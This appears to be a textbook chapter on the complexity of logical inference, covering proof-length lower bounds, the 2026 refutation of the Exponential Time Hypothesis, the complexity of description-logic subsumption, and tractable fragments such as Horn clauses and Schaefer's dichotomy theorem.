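Cook and Reckhow proved that some proof system gives every valid formula a proof of polynomial length if and only if NP = coNP. If such a system exists, its proofs are short certificates for validity, so validity is in NP. Since validity is coNP-complete, all of coNP is then in NP, and taking complements shows that all of NP is in coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, validity is in NP, and the program that checks its certificates is a proof system with short proofs.

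There are three possibilities, and nobody has excluded any of them.

| If | then for propositional entailment |
|---|---|
| P = NP | some program decides every query in polynomial time |
| P ≠ NP but NP = coNP | every entailed query has a short proof in some system, but no program decides every query in polynomial time |
| NP ≠ coNP | in every proof system, some entailed queries have no proof of polynomial length |

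A proof that NP ≠ coNP would also show that P ≠ NP, because P = NP would make P, NP and coNP equal. This gives researchers a reason to study one proof system at a time and look for valid formulas that have no short proofs in that system.

### Resolution and the pigeonhole principle

In 1985 Armin Haken found such formulas for resolution. They express the pigeonhole principle, which states that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have a hole to themselves if there are only n holes. A hospital would encounter it with n + 1 patients and n beds. Let b(i, j) be the letter for "patient i is in bed j". The KB contains two kinds of clause:

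- for each patient i, b(i, 1) ∨ b(i, 2) ∨ … ∨ b(i, n);
- for each bed j and each pair of patients i and k, ¬b(i, j) ∨ ¬b(k, j).

With 20 beds and 21 patients, the KB has 420 letters and 4,221 clauses. A person can see by counting that it is unsatisfiable. Haken proved that the number of steps in any resolution proof of this is exponential in n. The KB has only about n³/2 clauses, so the proof length grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the KB.

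Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi published a simpler proof in 1996. They consider only those allocations that put one patient in every bed and leave one patient without a bed. In any such allocation, "patient i is not in bed j" means the same as "some other patient is in bed j", so we can rewrite every clause without negation. The rest of the argument has two steps:

1. *Every resolution proof contains a wide clause.* Give each clause a score, the smallest number of "patient i has a bed" clauses that together imply it in these allocations. The KB's own clauses score at most 1, and the empty clause scores n + 1. Resolving two clauses produces one that scores no more than their sum, so some clause in the proof scores between a third and two-thirds of n + 1. Fix a smallest set of patients whose clauses imply that clause. For any patient i in the set, some allocation leaves i without a bed and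 makes the clause false. If we now give i the bed of any patient outside the set, the clause becomes true, so it must mention i in that bed. Counting these pairs of patients and beds gives more than 2n²/9 letters.
2. *In a short proof, we could remove all the wide clauses.* Call a clause wide if it contains at least n²/10 letters, about a tenth of the total. Some letter b(i, j) then occurs in about a tenth of the wide clauses. If we put patient i in bed j for good, those clauses become true and drop out, and what is left is a proof for n patients and n − 1 beds. If the original proof had fewer than 2^(n/20) wide clauses, we could eliminate them all by repeating this for less than a third of the beds. But a proof for the remaining beds, about 0.67n of them, must still contain a clause with more than n²/10 letters, by step 1.

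The theorem concerns resolution and does not show that the pigeonhole principle lacks short proofs altogether. In 1976 Cook had already found proofs of polynomial length in a system that adds definitions to resolution. His definitions introduce new letters for a smaller allocation. If patient i is in the last bed, i moves to wherever the last patient was, and otherwise i stays put:

c(i, j) ↔ b(i, j) ∨ (b(i, n) ∧ b(n + 1, j)).

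If the original allocation gave n + 1 patients a bed each among n beds, the new one gives n patients a bed each among n − 1 beds. Repeating the step eventually puts two patients in one bed, which is an immediate contradiction. A program limited to resolution cannot introduce these definitions, so it takes exponential time on this KB, even though the definitions allow a short proof.

Researchers have since proved similar results for stronger systems. In *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, Braun (2026), working with Claude and GPT models, proved one for resolution over parities, whose clauses can also state that a sum of letters is even or odd. His formulas represent each pigeon's hole as a binary number. With 2³² holes, every proof has more than e¹²⁸ lines, or about 4 × 10⁵⁵. Krajíček (2026), in *Pseudo-solutions of polynomial systems*, discusses a stronger family,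 whose lines are formulas of limited depth that can count modulo a prime. Researchers have been looking for a comparable result for these systems for more than thirty years. Textbook systems, which allow any formula as a line, are stronger still, and no one has ruled out that they give every valid formula a short proof.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P ≠ NP, an algorithm can be much faster than a truth table. Given the clause p ∨ q ∨ r, a program can consider three cases: p is true; p is false and q is true; or both are false and r is true. These cases settle one, two and three letters respectively, and repeating the split leads to about 1.84ⁿ cases instead of 2ⁿ. John D. Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) mentions a refinement, published by Monien and Speckenmeyer in 1985, that takes about 1.62ⁿ steps. For 300 letters, this reduces 2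 × 10⁹⁰ to about 5 × 10⁶².

Later algorithms lowered the base further. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, so the base cannot be brought arbitrarily close to 1.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16 without human input. For any fixed k, both companies' algorithms solve k-SAT, where clauses have at most k literals, in time

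2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)),

multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of letters and clauses. The O allows for a constant factor. The exponent, divided by n, approaches 0 as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every positive c.

The algorithms count satisfying assignments, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with the formula (p ∨ q) ∧ (q ∨ r), which five of the eight assignments satisfy. If the two clauses shared no variables, we could count the satisfying assignments of each and multiply. They share q, so the method replaces q in the second clause with (1 − T)q + Tr, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. The total over all assignments is then 5 − 2T. When T = 1, the second clause contains only r, so the formula splits and the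 total is 3 × 1 = 3. From this value and the line's slope, −2, the method calculates the total at T = 0, which is 5. For large formulas, the total is a polynomial of higher degree, and the hard part is making the formula split almost completely at enough values of T.

The running time is still far from polynomial. Written as a power of 2, a polynomial bound has an exponent that grows no faster than a multiple of log n. For example, n³ equals 2^(3·log₂ n). For a million letters, n³ is about 2⁶⁰, whereas the new bound is about 2^700,000 even if its hidden constant is 1.

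The speed-up also begins only on inputs far too large to fit in a computer's memory. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the paper's own parameters to calculate the input size at which each algorithm stops being exhaustive search. The algorithm that achieves the stated bound tries every assignment on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The algorithm in the main text does so on any input with fewer than 2^(10¹⁰) variables.

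Later work has lowered some of these thresholds. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) reduces the size at which that algorithm starts to outperform the best earlier ones from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The paper also proves that no algorithm in a broad class containing Anthropic's can outperform the earlier ones on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Others have simplified the refutation, but the exponent has not improved, and Brunner and colleagues gave the same one in November.

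For a KB author, the length of the KB is a more natural measure than the number of letters. Tseitin's conversion turns any propositional KB and negated query of total length L into a 3-SAT formula of length proportional to L. The new algorithms take 2^(O(L/√log L)) steps on this formula, a bound that Brunner and colleagues note for formulas already in clause form. Propositional entailment can therefore be decided in time subexponential in the length of the KB and query, whatever the form of the sentences.

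### Why the speed-up does not extend to all of NP

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not necessarily speed up every problem in NP, even though they all reduce to 3-SAT. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow explains that the reductions can increase the number of variables, and the new algorithm's gain is too small to make up for it. If a reduction turns an input of size n into a formula with n² variables, the new algorithm takes roughly 2^(n²/√log n) steps, which is much worse than trying 2ⁿ possibilities directly. Fortnow's examples of problems that gain nothing are Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total, and Traveling Salesman, which asks for a shortest round trip. Their best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2ⁿ steps. Obtaining subexponential algorithms for all of NP this way would require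 solving 3-SAT in time 2^(n^o(1)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as n^0.01.

Even a logarithmic increase in the number of variables is too much. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems that ask for a connected set of points in a network. A natural way to express connectedness is to give each point a pointer to its parent in a tree, which takes about log n variables per point and n·log n in total. The extra factor of log n outweighs the √log n that the algorithm saves. By contrast, Vertex Cover, which asks for a small set of points that touches every link, becomes subexponential because it has a reduction to 3-SAT that avoids this increase.

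Many of the lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis hold in a slightly weaker form under an older conjecture. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability for clauses on inputs of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)). The new algorithms are consistent with their conjecture, because the exponent in their running time exceeds L^0.99 for large L. Brunner and colleagues show how to derive lower bounds from the conjecture. For example, the exponential time hypothesis ruled out solving 3-SAT on planar formulas in time 2^(o(√n)), and the older conjecture rules out time 2^(n^(0.5−ε)) for every ε > 0.

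P versus NP and NP versus coNP both remain open. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt on P versus NP that began on November 22, 2026. In about twenty hours, its AI agents proved 457 computer-checked lemmas, but these did not bring an answer visibly closer. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). The result means that no polynomial-size circuits that add and multiply numbers can compute the permanent, a relative of the determinant. It does not settle whether a program can decide propositional entailment in polynomial time.

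## How small additions to a language make inference intractable

Leaving "or" and "not" out of a language does not guarantee tractable inference, even though the proof that propositional entailment is coNP-complete uses both throughout. Many AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s described classes of objects in languages without these operators. In 1984 Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque showed that inference in one such language, which has only four operators, is intractable unless P = NP, and that removing one of the four makes it fast.

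### Describing a class

A frame describes a class by naming more general classes and restricting the attributes of its members. In *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, Brachman and Levesque give the example of a person who has at least one child and whose sons are all lawyers and daughters are all doctors.

Descriptions like this one imply relationships that nobody has to record. For example, every person with at least three male children is also a person with at least two children. Class A subsumes class B when the definitions imply that every B is an A. Subsumption is a special case of entailment, since A subsumes B exactly when the definitions, written in first-order logic, entail ∀x (B(x) → A(x)). A general theorem prover could therefore test for subsumption, but a specialised algorithm might be much faster.

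Early systems tested subsumption by representing each description as a labelled graph and checking whether one graph fitted inside the other. Donini, Lenzerini and colleagues (1995), in *The Complexity of Concept Languages*, point out that this method's positive answers are correct but its negative answers can be wrong. For years nobody could say precisely which cases it missed, because subsumption had no definition apart from the program. Brachman and Levesque complained that the word meant "what the code does to compute it". They defined it by interpretations instead, which made it possible to prove that an algorithm is correct or that no fast algorithm exists.

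Their language, FL, has expressions for classes and for roles, which are two-place relations such as "child". If y is a child of x, then y is a filler of the role for x. The grammar has two rules:

- A class is an atom, (AND C₁ … Cₙ), (ALL r C) or (SOME r).
- A role is an atom or (RESTR r C).

Here C stands for any class and r for any role. An interpretation assigns a set of objects to each atomic class and a set of pairs of objects to each atomic role. The operators have the same meaning in every interpretation.

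| Expression | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| (AND C₁ … Cₙ) | objects that belong to all the listed classes |
| (ALL r C) | objects whose r-fillers all belong to C |
| (SOME r) | objects with at least one r-filler |
| (RESTR r C) | pairs (x, y) in which y is an r-filler of x and belongs to C |

RESTR narrows a role to fillers of a given class, so (RESTR child male) means "son". The proud parent in the example becomes

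(AND person (SOME child) (ALL (RESTR child male) lawyer) (ALL (RESTR child female) doctor)).

Someone without children belongs to (ALL child doctor), just as a sentence of the form "for every x" is true when it applies to nothing.

FL-minus is FL without RESTR. An author can still introduce "son" as an atomic role, but the language cannot connect sons with children. Even if all of someone's children are rich, it does not follow in FL-minus that all their sons are.

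### A fast algorithm for FL-minus

To decide whether class a subsumes class b, the algorithm first tidies both descriptions and then compares them piece by piece. Let a be the class of people whose children are all doctors with a specialty:

(AND person (ALL child (AND doctor (SOME specialty)))).

Let b be a longer description:

(AND (AND person rich) (SOME child) (ALL child doctor) (ALL child (AND tall (SOME specialty)))).

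1. *Remove nested ANDs.* The inner AND around "person" and "rich" disappears, which leaves b with five components.
2. *Merge the ALL components for each role.* The last two components of b become (ALL child (AND doctor tall (SOME specialty))).
3. *Find a match in b for every component of a.* An atom or a SOME must itself occur in b. A component (ALL r C) needs a component (ALL r D) in b such that C subsumes D, which the algorithm tests by calling itself.

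The atom "person" occurs in b. For the other component of a, the algorithm checks whether (AND doctor (SOME specialty)) subsumes (AND doctor tall (SOME specialty)). It does, because both "doctor" and (SOME specialty) occur in the second expression.

The whole procedure takes time proportional to n² on descriptions of length n, because merging and the final comparison may each require a pass through the description for every element in it.

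A yes is always correct, because each component of a follows from a component of b. To show that a no is also correct, Brachman and Levesque construct a countermodel. Suppose we ask whether b subsumes a. The algorithm answers no because "rich" does not occur in a. Take a domain with two objects, 0 and 1. Both belong to every atomic class except "rich", which contains only 1. For every role, the only filler for either object is 1. Object 1 then belongs to every class that the language can describe. Object 0 belongs to a, because it is a person and its only child is 1, but it does not belong to b, because it is not rich. Similar constructions deal with a missing SOME or ALL.

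### Reasoning by cases without "or" or "not"

Once the language includes RESTR, this comparison is no longer enough. In one of Brachman and Levesque's examples, all of a man's children are rich and all of his rich children are doctors. It follows that all his children are doctors, but only from the two components together. We might hope to fix this with another merging step, but other examples are harder. Suppose that a hospital describes a class of wards as follows:

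(AND (ALL (RESTR patient (SOME allergy)) banded) (ALL (RESTR patient (ALL allergy mild)) banded)).

In these wards, every patient with an allergy wears a wristband, and so does every patient whose allergies are all mild. It follows that every patient wears one. The first component covers patients who have an allergy, and the second covers those who have none, because a patient with no allergies counts as someone whose allergies are all mild. The class (ALL patient banded) therefore subsumes this description, although we have to consider two cases to see it.

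*Attributive concept descriptions with complements* (Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka, 1991) gives an equivalence that explains how this happens. The expression (ALL (RESTR r C) D) means that every r-filler either is not a C or is a D. RESTR inside ALL therefore expresses an implication, which implicitly contains a "not" and an "or".

Brachman and Levesque used this to translate entailment between two propositional formulas, each a conjunction of clauses, into subsumption. The translation uses two extra roles and two extra atoms, which they call R, S, A and B. Here the roles are called row and mark, and the atoms void and deleted. An object can be thought of as a truth table whose rows may have marks. A letter p is true in a row if the row has a mark of class p. A mark can be void, and a row can be deleted.

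In the KB about Ben's allergies, p stands for a penicillin allergy, q for an aspirin allergy and r for a red wristband. The clause p → r, or ¬p ∨ r, becomes

(AND (SOME (RESTR mark p)) (ALL (RESTR mark r) void)).

Consider a row with no void marks. It satisfies the SOME part if it has a p-mark, so p is true. It satisfies the ALL part only if it has no r-marks, since any such mark would have to be void, so r is false. The expression therefore describes exactly the rows that make the clause *false*. In every clause, each negated letter produces a SOME and each unnegated letter produces an ALL, so p ∨ q becomes

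(AND (ALL (RESTR mark p) void) (ALL (RESTR mark q) void)).

Write F(c) for the translation of a clause c. Ben's KB becomes the AND of four components:

- (ALL (RESTR row (SOME (RESTR mark void))) deleted)
- (ALL (RESTR row F(p ∨ q)) deleted)
- (ALL (RESTR row F(p → r)) deleted)
- (ALL (RESTR row F(q → r)) deleted)

This is the class of tables in which every row that has a void mark or makes some clause false is deleted. The query r becomes the class of tables in which every row that has a void mark or makes r false is deleted.

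The query's class subsumes the KB's class exactly when the KB entails the query. If the entailment holds, every row that makes the query false also makes some clause of the KB false, so that row is deleted in every table in the KB's class. If the entailment fails, some assignment makes the KB true and the query false. A table whose only row represents this assignment, has no void marks and is not deleted belongs to the KB's class but not to the query's.

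For Ben, every row in which r is false is deleted, because such a row makes p → r false if it has a p-mark, q → r false if it has a q-mark, and p ∨ q false if it has neither. The language has no symbol for "or" or "not", but in any row without void marks, (SOME (RESTR mark p)) behaves like p and (ALL (RESTR mark p) void) behaves like ¬p.

The translation takes polynomial time, so subsumption in FL is coNP-hard. In their 1984 paper, Levesque and Brachman called the problem coNP-complete, which would also require every failed subsumption to have a short certificate. They claimed only coNP-hardness in their revised 1985 paper. Donini and colleagues later proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete.

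### Two sources of complexity

Comparing FL with ALC helps explain this result. ALC has AND, OR, NOT, ALL and a stronger form of SOME, in which (SOME r C) means that at least one r-filler belongs to C. Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka introduced ALC and proved that its subsumption problem is PSPACE-complete. They reduced subsumption to satisfiability, since C subsumes D exactly when no object can belong to (AND D (NOT C)).

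Their method tries to build an interpretation in which the class has a member. It starts with one object and breaks down the class's description. For an OR, it chooses one alternative. For a SOME, it creates a new filler, and for an ALL, it passes the requirement on to every filler. An attempt fails when some object has to be both in an atomic class and outside it. If every attempt fails, the class is unsatisfiable.

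Two things can make this search long, and Donini and colleagues examined what happens when a language allows only one of them.

OR adds alternatives to try, and each OR can double the number of attempts to build a satisfying interpretation. If the language has OR but only the plain SOME of FL, a successful interpretation stays small, because one filler for each role is enough to meet all the requirements at any point. It therefore serves as a short certificate, and satisfiability is NP-complete. Subsumption is coNP-hard, as in propositional logic.

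*Interpretations that are too large.* The stronger SOME can force an object to have several different fillers. Suppose that a person must have a child who is male and a child who is not, that the same must be true of each of these children, and so on for n generations. The description grows in proportion to n, but the last generation has at least 2ⁿ members. Without OR there are no alternatives to choose between, and any contradiction appears along a single line of descent, which is a short certificate of *unsatisfiability*. Satisfiability is therefore in coNP. Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka credit Donini and others with proving that it is coNP-complete and that subsumption is NP-complete.

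ALC combines both difficulties, since an interpretation may have exponentially many objects, with alternatives to consider at each. A program can still examine one path through these objects at a time and reuse the memory for the next, which keeps the problem in PSPACE.

FL also has both sources of complexity, and both come from RESTR. Under ALL, RESTR provides a hidden OR. Under SOME, it provides the stronger SOME of ALC, because (SOME (RESTR r C)) requires a filler that belongs to C. An object like 1 in the countermodel above belongs to every class, so satisfiability in FL is trivial, and the difficulty arises only when we compare two classes.

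### Additions that are harmless separately

An operator's appearance is a poor guide to whether adding it will make inference intractable. Brachman and Levesque report that FL-minus remains tractable with two additions that look more powerful than RESTR. One is AT-LEAST, which requires a role to have at least a given number of fillers, and the other links roles into chains. Together they can describe a person with at least two grandchildren.

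Other operators make subsumption intractable only in combination. FL-minus stays tractable if we add either AT-LEAST and AT-MOST or an operator that forms the intersection of two roles. *Computational Complexity of Terminological Reasoning in BACK*, Nebel's study of the language of the BACK system, shows that subsumption is coNP-hard if we add all three.

A committee illustrates the proof. Each post on it, such as treasurer or secretary, is a narrower version of the role "member". One person may hold several posts, but conflicting requirements prevent anyone from holding every post in certain groups. The class of committees with at least three members subsumes this description unless two people could fill all the posts between them. They could do so only if the posts can be divided into two parts, neither of which contains a whole forbidden group. Deciding whether such a division exists is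 an NP-complete problem known as set splitting.

The result also refuted a published conjecture about the KANDOR system, whose designer had expected complete inference to be tractable. The same proof works for KANDOR, even though it had no operator for intersecting roles, because it could require a role to have a given number of fillers from a given class.

### Definitions that refer to other definitions

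These results all concern comparing two complete descriptions. In a real system, people name classes and use those names in later definitions. They might define a parent as a person with at least one child, and then a mother as a female parent. To compare two named classes, a program can unfold them, replacing each name with its definition until only atoms remain. Until 1990, researchers analyzing these languages usually assumed that the classes were already unfolded and counted only the time for the comparison.

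Unfolding can take exponential time. Nebel, Wölfl and Lindner (2015), in *Principles of Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, show this with a chain of definitions that uses only AND and ALL. With family roles, it looks like this:

- C₁ = (AND (ALL son doctor) (ALL daughter doctor))
- C₂ = (AND (ALL son C₁) (ALL daughter C₁))
- C₃ = (AND (ALL son C₂) (ALL daughter C₂))

Each definition mentions the previous one twice, so each step doubles the size of the unfolded description.

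| Number of definitions | Occurrences of "doctor" after unfolding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 |

A cleverer program might not need to unfold anything, so this explosion does not show that the problem is hard. Programs for unification face a similar explosion and avoid it by storing repeated terms only once. Nebel (1990), in *Reasoning and Revision in Hybrid Representation Systems*, proved that no such technique will work here unless P = NP. Subsumption is coNP-complete even in a language that has only AND, ALL and definitions, and even if no definition refers to itself, directly or indirectly.

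His proof uses finite automata. A nondeterministic finite automaton is a diagram of states joined by labelled arrows, and it accepts a word if some path from the starting state to an accepting state spells that word. If the diagram has no loops, the automaton accepts only finitely many words, though possibly exponentially many. Deciding whether two loop-free automata accept the same words is coNP-complete.

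Nebel turns every state into a defined class and every label into a role. An arrow labelled r from state q to state q′ adds the component (ALL r q′) to the definition of q. An accepting state also gets an atom, such as "doctor". Unfolding the starting state gives one component for each accepted word. For example, the word "son, daughter" gives (ALL son (ALL daughter doctor)).

Two classes in this language are equivalent exactly when they unfold to the same set of components. If only one of the classes has this component, we can build a countermodel from a man, his son and his son's daughter, where only the granddaughter is not a doctor. The man then belongs to the class without the component but not to the other. An algorithm for subsumption could test equivalence by checking subsumption in both directions, so it would also decide whether the two automata accept the same words.

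A single word on which the two classes differ is a short certificate that they are not equivalent. A program can check it by following the definitions along that word, without unfolding the rest. Equivalence is therefore in coNP. Subsumption is too, because C subsumes D exactly when D is equivalent to (AND C D).

A program could try to merge components without unfolding the names. It would combine (ALL son X) and (ALL son Y) into (ALL son (AND X Y)), and at the next level it may have to combine the definitions of X and Y in the same way. There are up to 2ⁿ combinations of n defined classes, and the program may encounter exponentially many of them.

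The theorem applies to FL-minus with definitions and to the language of Krypton, whose designers had left out RESTR partly because of its complexity. Donini and colleagues accept that definitions are an unavoidable source of complexity in theory, but they analyse unfolded descriptions because they believe the harmful definitions do not occur in practice. Nebel explains why such definitions might be rare. If the longest definition has m symbols and the longest chain of definitions has n steps, unfolding produces a description of at most about mⁿ symbols. This is no larger than the whole set of definitions when n is at most the base-m logarithm of the set's size.

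### From undecidable KL-ONE to OWL 2

KL-ONE, the system from which most of these languages descend, allowed authors to require that two chains of roles lead to the same fillers. For example, an author could describe a woman whose children's teachers are the same people as her neighbours' friends. In 1989 Manfred Schmidt-Schauß proved that subsumption is undecidable in any language that combines such requirements with AND and ALL, including KL-ONE and its successor NIKL. Equations between chains of roles behave like rules for replacing one string of symbols with another, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of such rules turns one given string into another.

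ALC avoids this problem because it translates into two-variable logic, which is decidable, whereas comparing two chains of roles generally requires more than two variables. However, general axioms make inference in ALC harder. A general axiom states that every member of one class belongs to another, and both classes may be arbitrary descriptions. Unlike a definition, which only introduces a name, such an axiom constrains every object in the domain, including each new filler that a program creates while testing a class. A few short axioms can require each object to have a successor and to carry an n-bit number one higher than its predecessor's. This forces a chain of 2ⁿ different objects, which is too long to store in polynomial memory.

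With general axioms, subsumption in ALC is EXPTIME-complete. A program can decide it by listing every combination of subexpressions that an object might satisfy, then repeatedly crossing out any combination that breaks an axiom or needs a filler that no remaining combination can provide. The class is satisfiable if some combination that includes it remains at the end. There are exponentially many combinations, so this takes exponential time.

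The language SHI extends ALC with transitive roles, inverse roles (such as "parent" for "child"), and statements that one role is included in another. Glimm and Kazakov showed in *Role Conjunctions in Expressive Description Logics* that adding role intersection, one of the operators that caused trouble in BACK, raises the complexity of inference in SHI from EXPTIME-complete to 2EXPTIME-complete. They attribute the increase to the interaction of role intersection with inverse roles, transitivity and role inclusion. The increase does not occur in SHQ, which lacks inverse roles but can count fillers.

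OWL, the Web Ontology Language, is the most widely used descendant of these languages. Its users publish definitions of classes on the web. OWL 2 DL is based on the logic SROIQ, which allows axioms about chains of roles, for example that a parent's brother is an uncle. Kazakov explains in *An Extension of Regularity Conditions for Complex Role Inclusion Axioms* that unrestricted axioms of this kind easily lead to undecidability. SROIQ therefore limits how they may refer to one another.

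Even with these limits, chains of roles can repeat the doubling that occurs with definitions. Under one axiom, two steps of r₀ imply one step of r₁. Under the next, two steps of r₁ imply one step of r₂, and so on, so that with n axioms, 2ⁿ steps of r₀ imply a single step of rₙ. *SRIQ and SROIQ are Harder than SHOIQ* (Kazakov, 2008) proved that reasoning in SROIQ is N2EXPTIME-complete, exponentially harder than in SHOIQ, a similar language without these axioms. Replying to a question on a W3C mailing list, Krötzsch (2011) traced the second exponential to the chains and noted that complex ones were rare in the ontologies of the time.

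Only some of these languages are intractable without an unproved assumption.

| Language | Complexity | Known to be intractable? |
|---|---|---|
| FL-minus without definitions | polynomial, about n² steps | no, it is tractable |
| AND and ALL with definitions | coNP-complete | only if P ≠ NP |
| FL; ALC without axioms | PSPACE-complete | only if P ≠ PSPACE |
| ALC with general axioms | EXPTIME-complete | yes |
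| SHI with role intersection | 2EXPTIME-complete | yes |
| SROIQ | N2EXPTIME-complete | yes |
| KL-ONE, NIKL | undecidable | yes, no algorithm exists |

For SROIQ, the table gives the complexity class of satisfiability, and subsumption belongs to the complementary class. The "yes" entries for ALC with general axioms, SHI with role intersection, and SROIQ follow from the time hierarchy theorem.

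## Languages with polynomial-time inference and what they cannot express

Levesque and Brachman attribute the difficulty of inference in first-order logic to the ways it lets an author leave details unspecified, and they give four examples.

| Sentence | What it leaves unsaid |
|---|---|
| John is not a student. | what he is instead |
| Bill or George is a parent of Sue. | which of them it is |
| Bill has a male cousin. | who the cousin is |
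| All of George's friends have children. | who the friends and children are, and whether he has any friends |

A program that reasons with such sentences may have to consider every way of filling the gaps. *The Tradeoff between Expressiveness and Tractability* (Brachman and Levesque, 2005) illustrates this with linear equations. The method taught in school solves n equations in about n³ steps. If each line instead offers a choice between two equations, the method has to run once for every combination, and 30 such lines produce more than a billion systems to solve. Languages with polynomial-time inference avoid this work by excluding some or all of the gaps.

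### Databases and complete knowledge

Databases forbid all four kinds of gap. Levesque and Brachman use the example of a university's course catalogue, which might contain these rows:

| Course | Department |
|---|---|
| csc248 | Computer Science |
| csc373 | Computer Science |
| mat100 | Mathematics |

Each row corresponds to an atomic sentence, such as Dept(csc248, computerScience). Asked how many courses the Computer Science department offers, a database program counts the rows and answers two. The atomic sentences alone do not entail this answer. There might be only one course, because csc248 and csc373 could name the same one, and there might be more than two, because the catalogue could be missing some. The program's answer depends on two further assumptions:

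- *The unique-name assumption.* Different constants name different objects. This adds csc248 ≠ csc373 to the KB, and a similar sentence for every other pair of constants.
- *The closed-world assumption.* Every atomic sentence that the KB does not entail is false. Here it adds ∀x (Dept(x, computerScience) → x = csc248 ∨ x = csc373), and similar sentences for the other departments and predicates.

The enlarged KB entails that there are exactly two courses, so counting rows gives the right answer. Counting no longer works if the KB can contain "or". Suppose we learn that csc148 or csc149 is also a Computer Science course, and that csc373 is the department's only course with an odd number. Then csc149 does not belong to the department, so csc148 does, and the total is three, although no row lists csc148 as a Computer Science course.

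Inference can be hard even with complete knowledge if the KB leaves it implicit. In Brachman and Levesque's example, the clauses p ∨ q, ¬p ∨ q and ¬p ∨ ¬q entail q and ¬p, which settles every query about the two letters, but a program has to reason by cases to derive them. They call a KB *vivid* if it lists its atomic facts explicitly and the two assumptions supply everything else. A program can then evaluate a query directly. It accepts α ∨ β if it accepts α or β, and it accepts ∃x α if it accepts α for some constant. Only the KB is restricted, so the query may use all the connectives and quantifiers.

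Levesque and Brachman compare such a knowledge base to a map, which cannot show that a river passes through one of two distant towns without showing which one.

### Horn clauses and forward chaining

A Horn clause is a clause with at most one unnegated letter. It can be a fact (such as "fever"), a rule whose conclusion is a single letter, or a constraint that certain letters are not all true. Horn clauses permit some incomplete knowledge, since a KB can include rules about what follows from pregnancy without settling whether the patient is pregnant.

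In 1984 William Dowling and Jean Gallier published algorithms that decide satisfiability for propositional Horn clauses in linear time. One approach, forward chaining, starts from the facts and applies rules until nothing new follows. Consider a KB with the facts "fever" and "cough" and four rules:

1. fever ∧ cough → infection
2. infection → swab
3. infection ∧ swab → isolate
4. infection ∧ pregnant → ultrasound

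The program keeps a queue of letters established as true and, for each rule, a counter of its unconfirmed conditions. It takes letters from the queue one at a time and subtracts 1 from the counter of every rule that has the letter as a condition. When a counter reaches 0, the program adds the rule's conclusion to the queue, unless that letter has been there before.

| Letter taken | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Added to the queue |
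|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | fever, cough |
| fever | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | |
| cough | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | infection |
| infection | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | swab |
| swab | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | isolate |
| isolate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |

The program takes each letter from the queue at most once and lowers a counter at most once for each condition in the rules, so with an index from letters to rules, its running time is proportional to the length of the KB. If the KB has constraints, the program also checks whether it has derived all the letters that some constraint forbids together. If it has, the KB is unsatisfiable.

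Every letter the program derives follows from the KB, and no other letter does. The interpretation that makes the derived letters true and all others false satisfies every rule, because if a rule's conditions are all derived, so is its conclusion. This interpretation is therefore a countermodel for "pregnant", "ultrasound" and every other letter the program did not derive, so it is enough to decide any query about a single letter.

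An "or" in a conclusion destroys this property. Suppose a doctor adds three rules:

- infection → viral ∨ bacterial
- viral → followUp
- bacterial → followUp

The KB now entails followUp, but forward chaining does not derive it, because neither "viral" nor "bacterial" follows from the KB. The program has to check both cases, and n rules of this kind can produce 2ⁿ combinations.

Adding a very limited form of "or" to Horn clauses makes entailment coNP-complete, as hard as in full propositional logic. For each letter p, we add a letter p′ with the clauses p ∨ p′ and ¬p ∨ ¬p′, so that p′ means "not p". We can then turn any clause into a Horn clause by replacing each positive literal p with ¬p′. For example, p ∨ q ∨ r becomes ¬p′ ∨ ¬q′ ∨ ¬r′. The only remaining non-Horn clauses are those of the form p ∨ p′.

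### Schaefer's dichotomy theorem

In 1978 Thomas Schaefer determined exactly which restrictions of this kind make propositional satisfiability tractable. A designer chooses a finite list of constraint forms, such as "x or y" and "if x and y, then z". A KB may apply these forms to any letters and join the results by "and". If it may also state that a given letter is true or that it is false, satisfiability is in P in four cases:

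- every form is equivalent to a conjunction of Horn clauses;
- every form is equivalent to a conjunction of clauses with at most one negated letter;
- every form is equivalent to a conjunction of clauses with at most two literals;
- every form is equivalent to a set of equations, each stating that the number of true letters in some group is even, or that it is odd.

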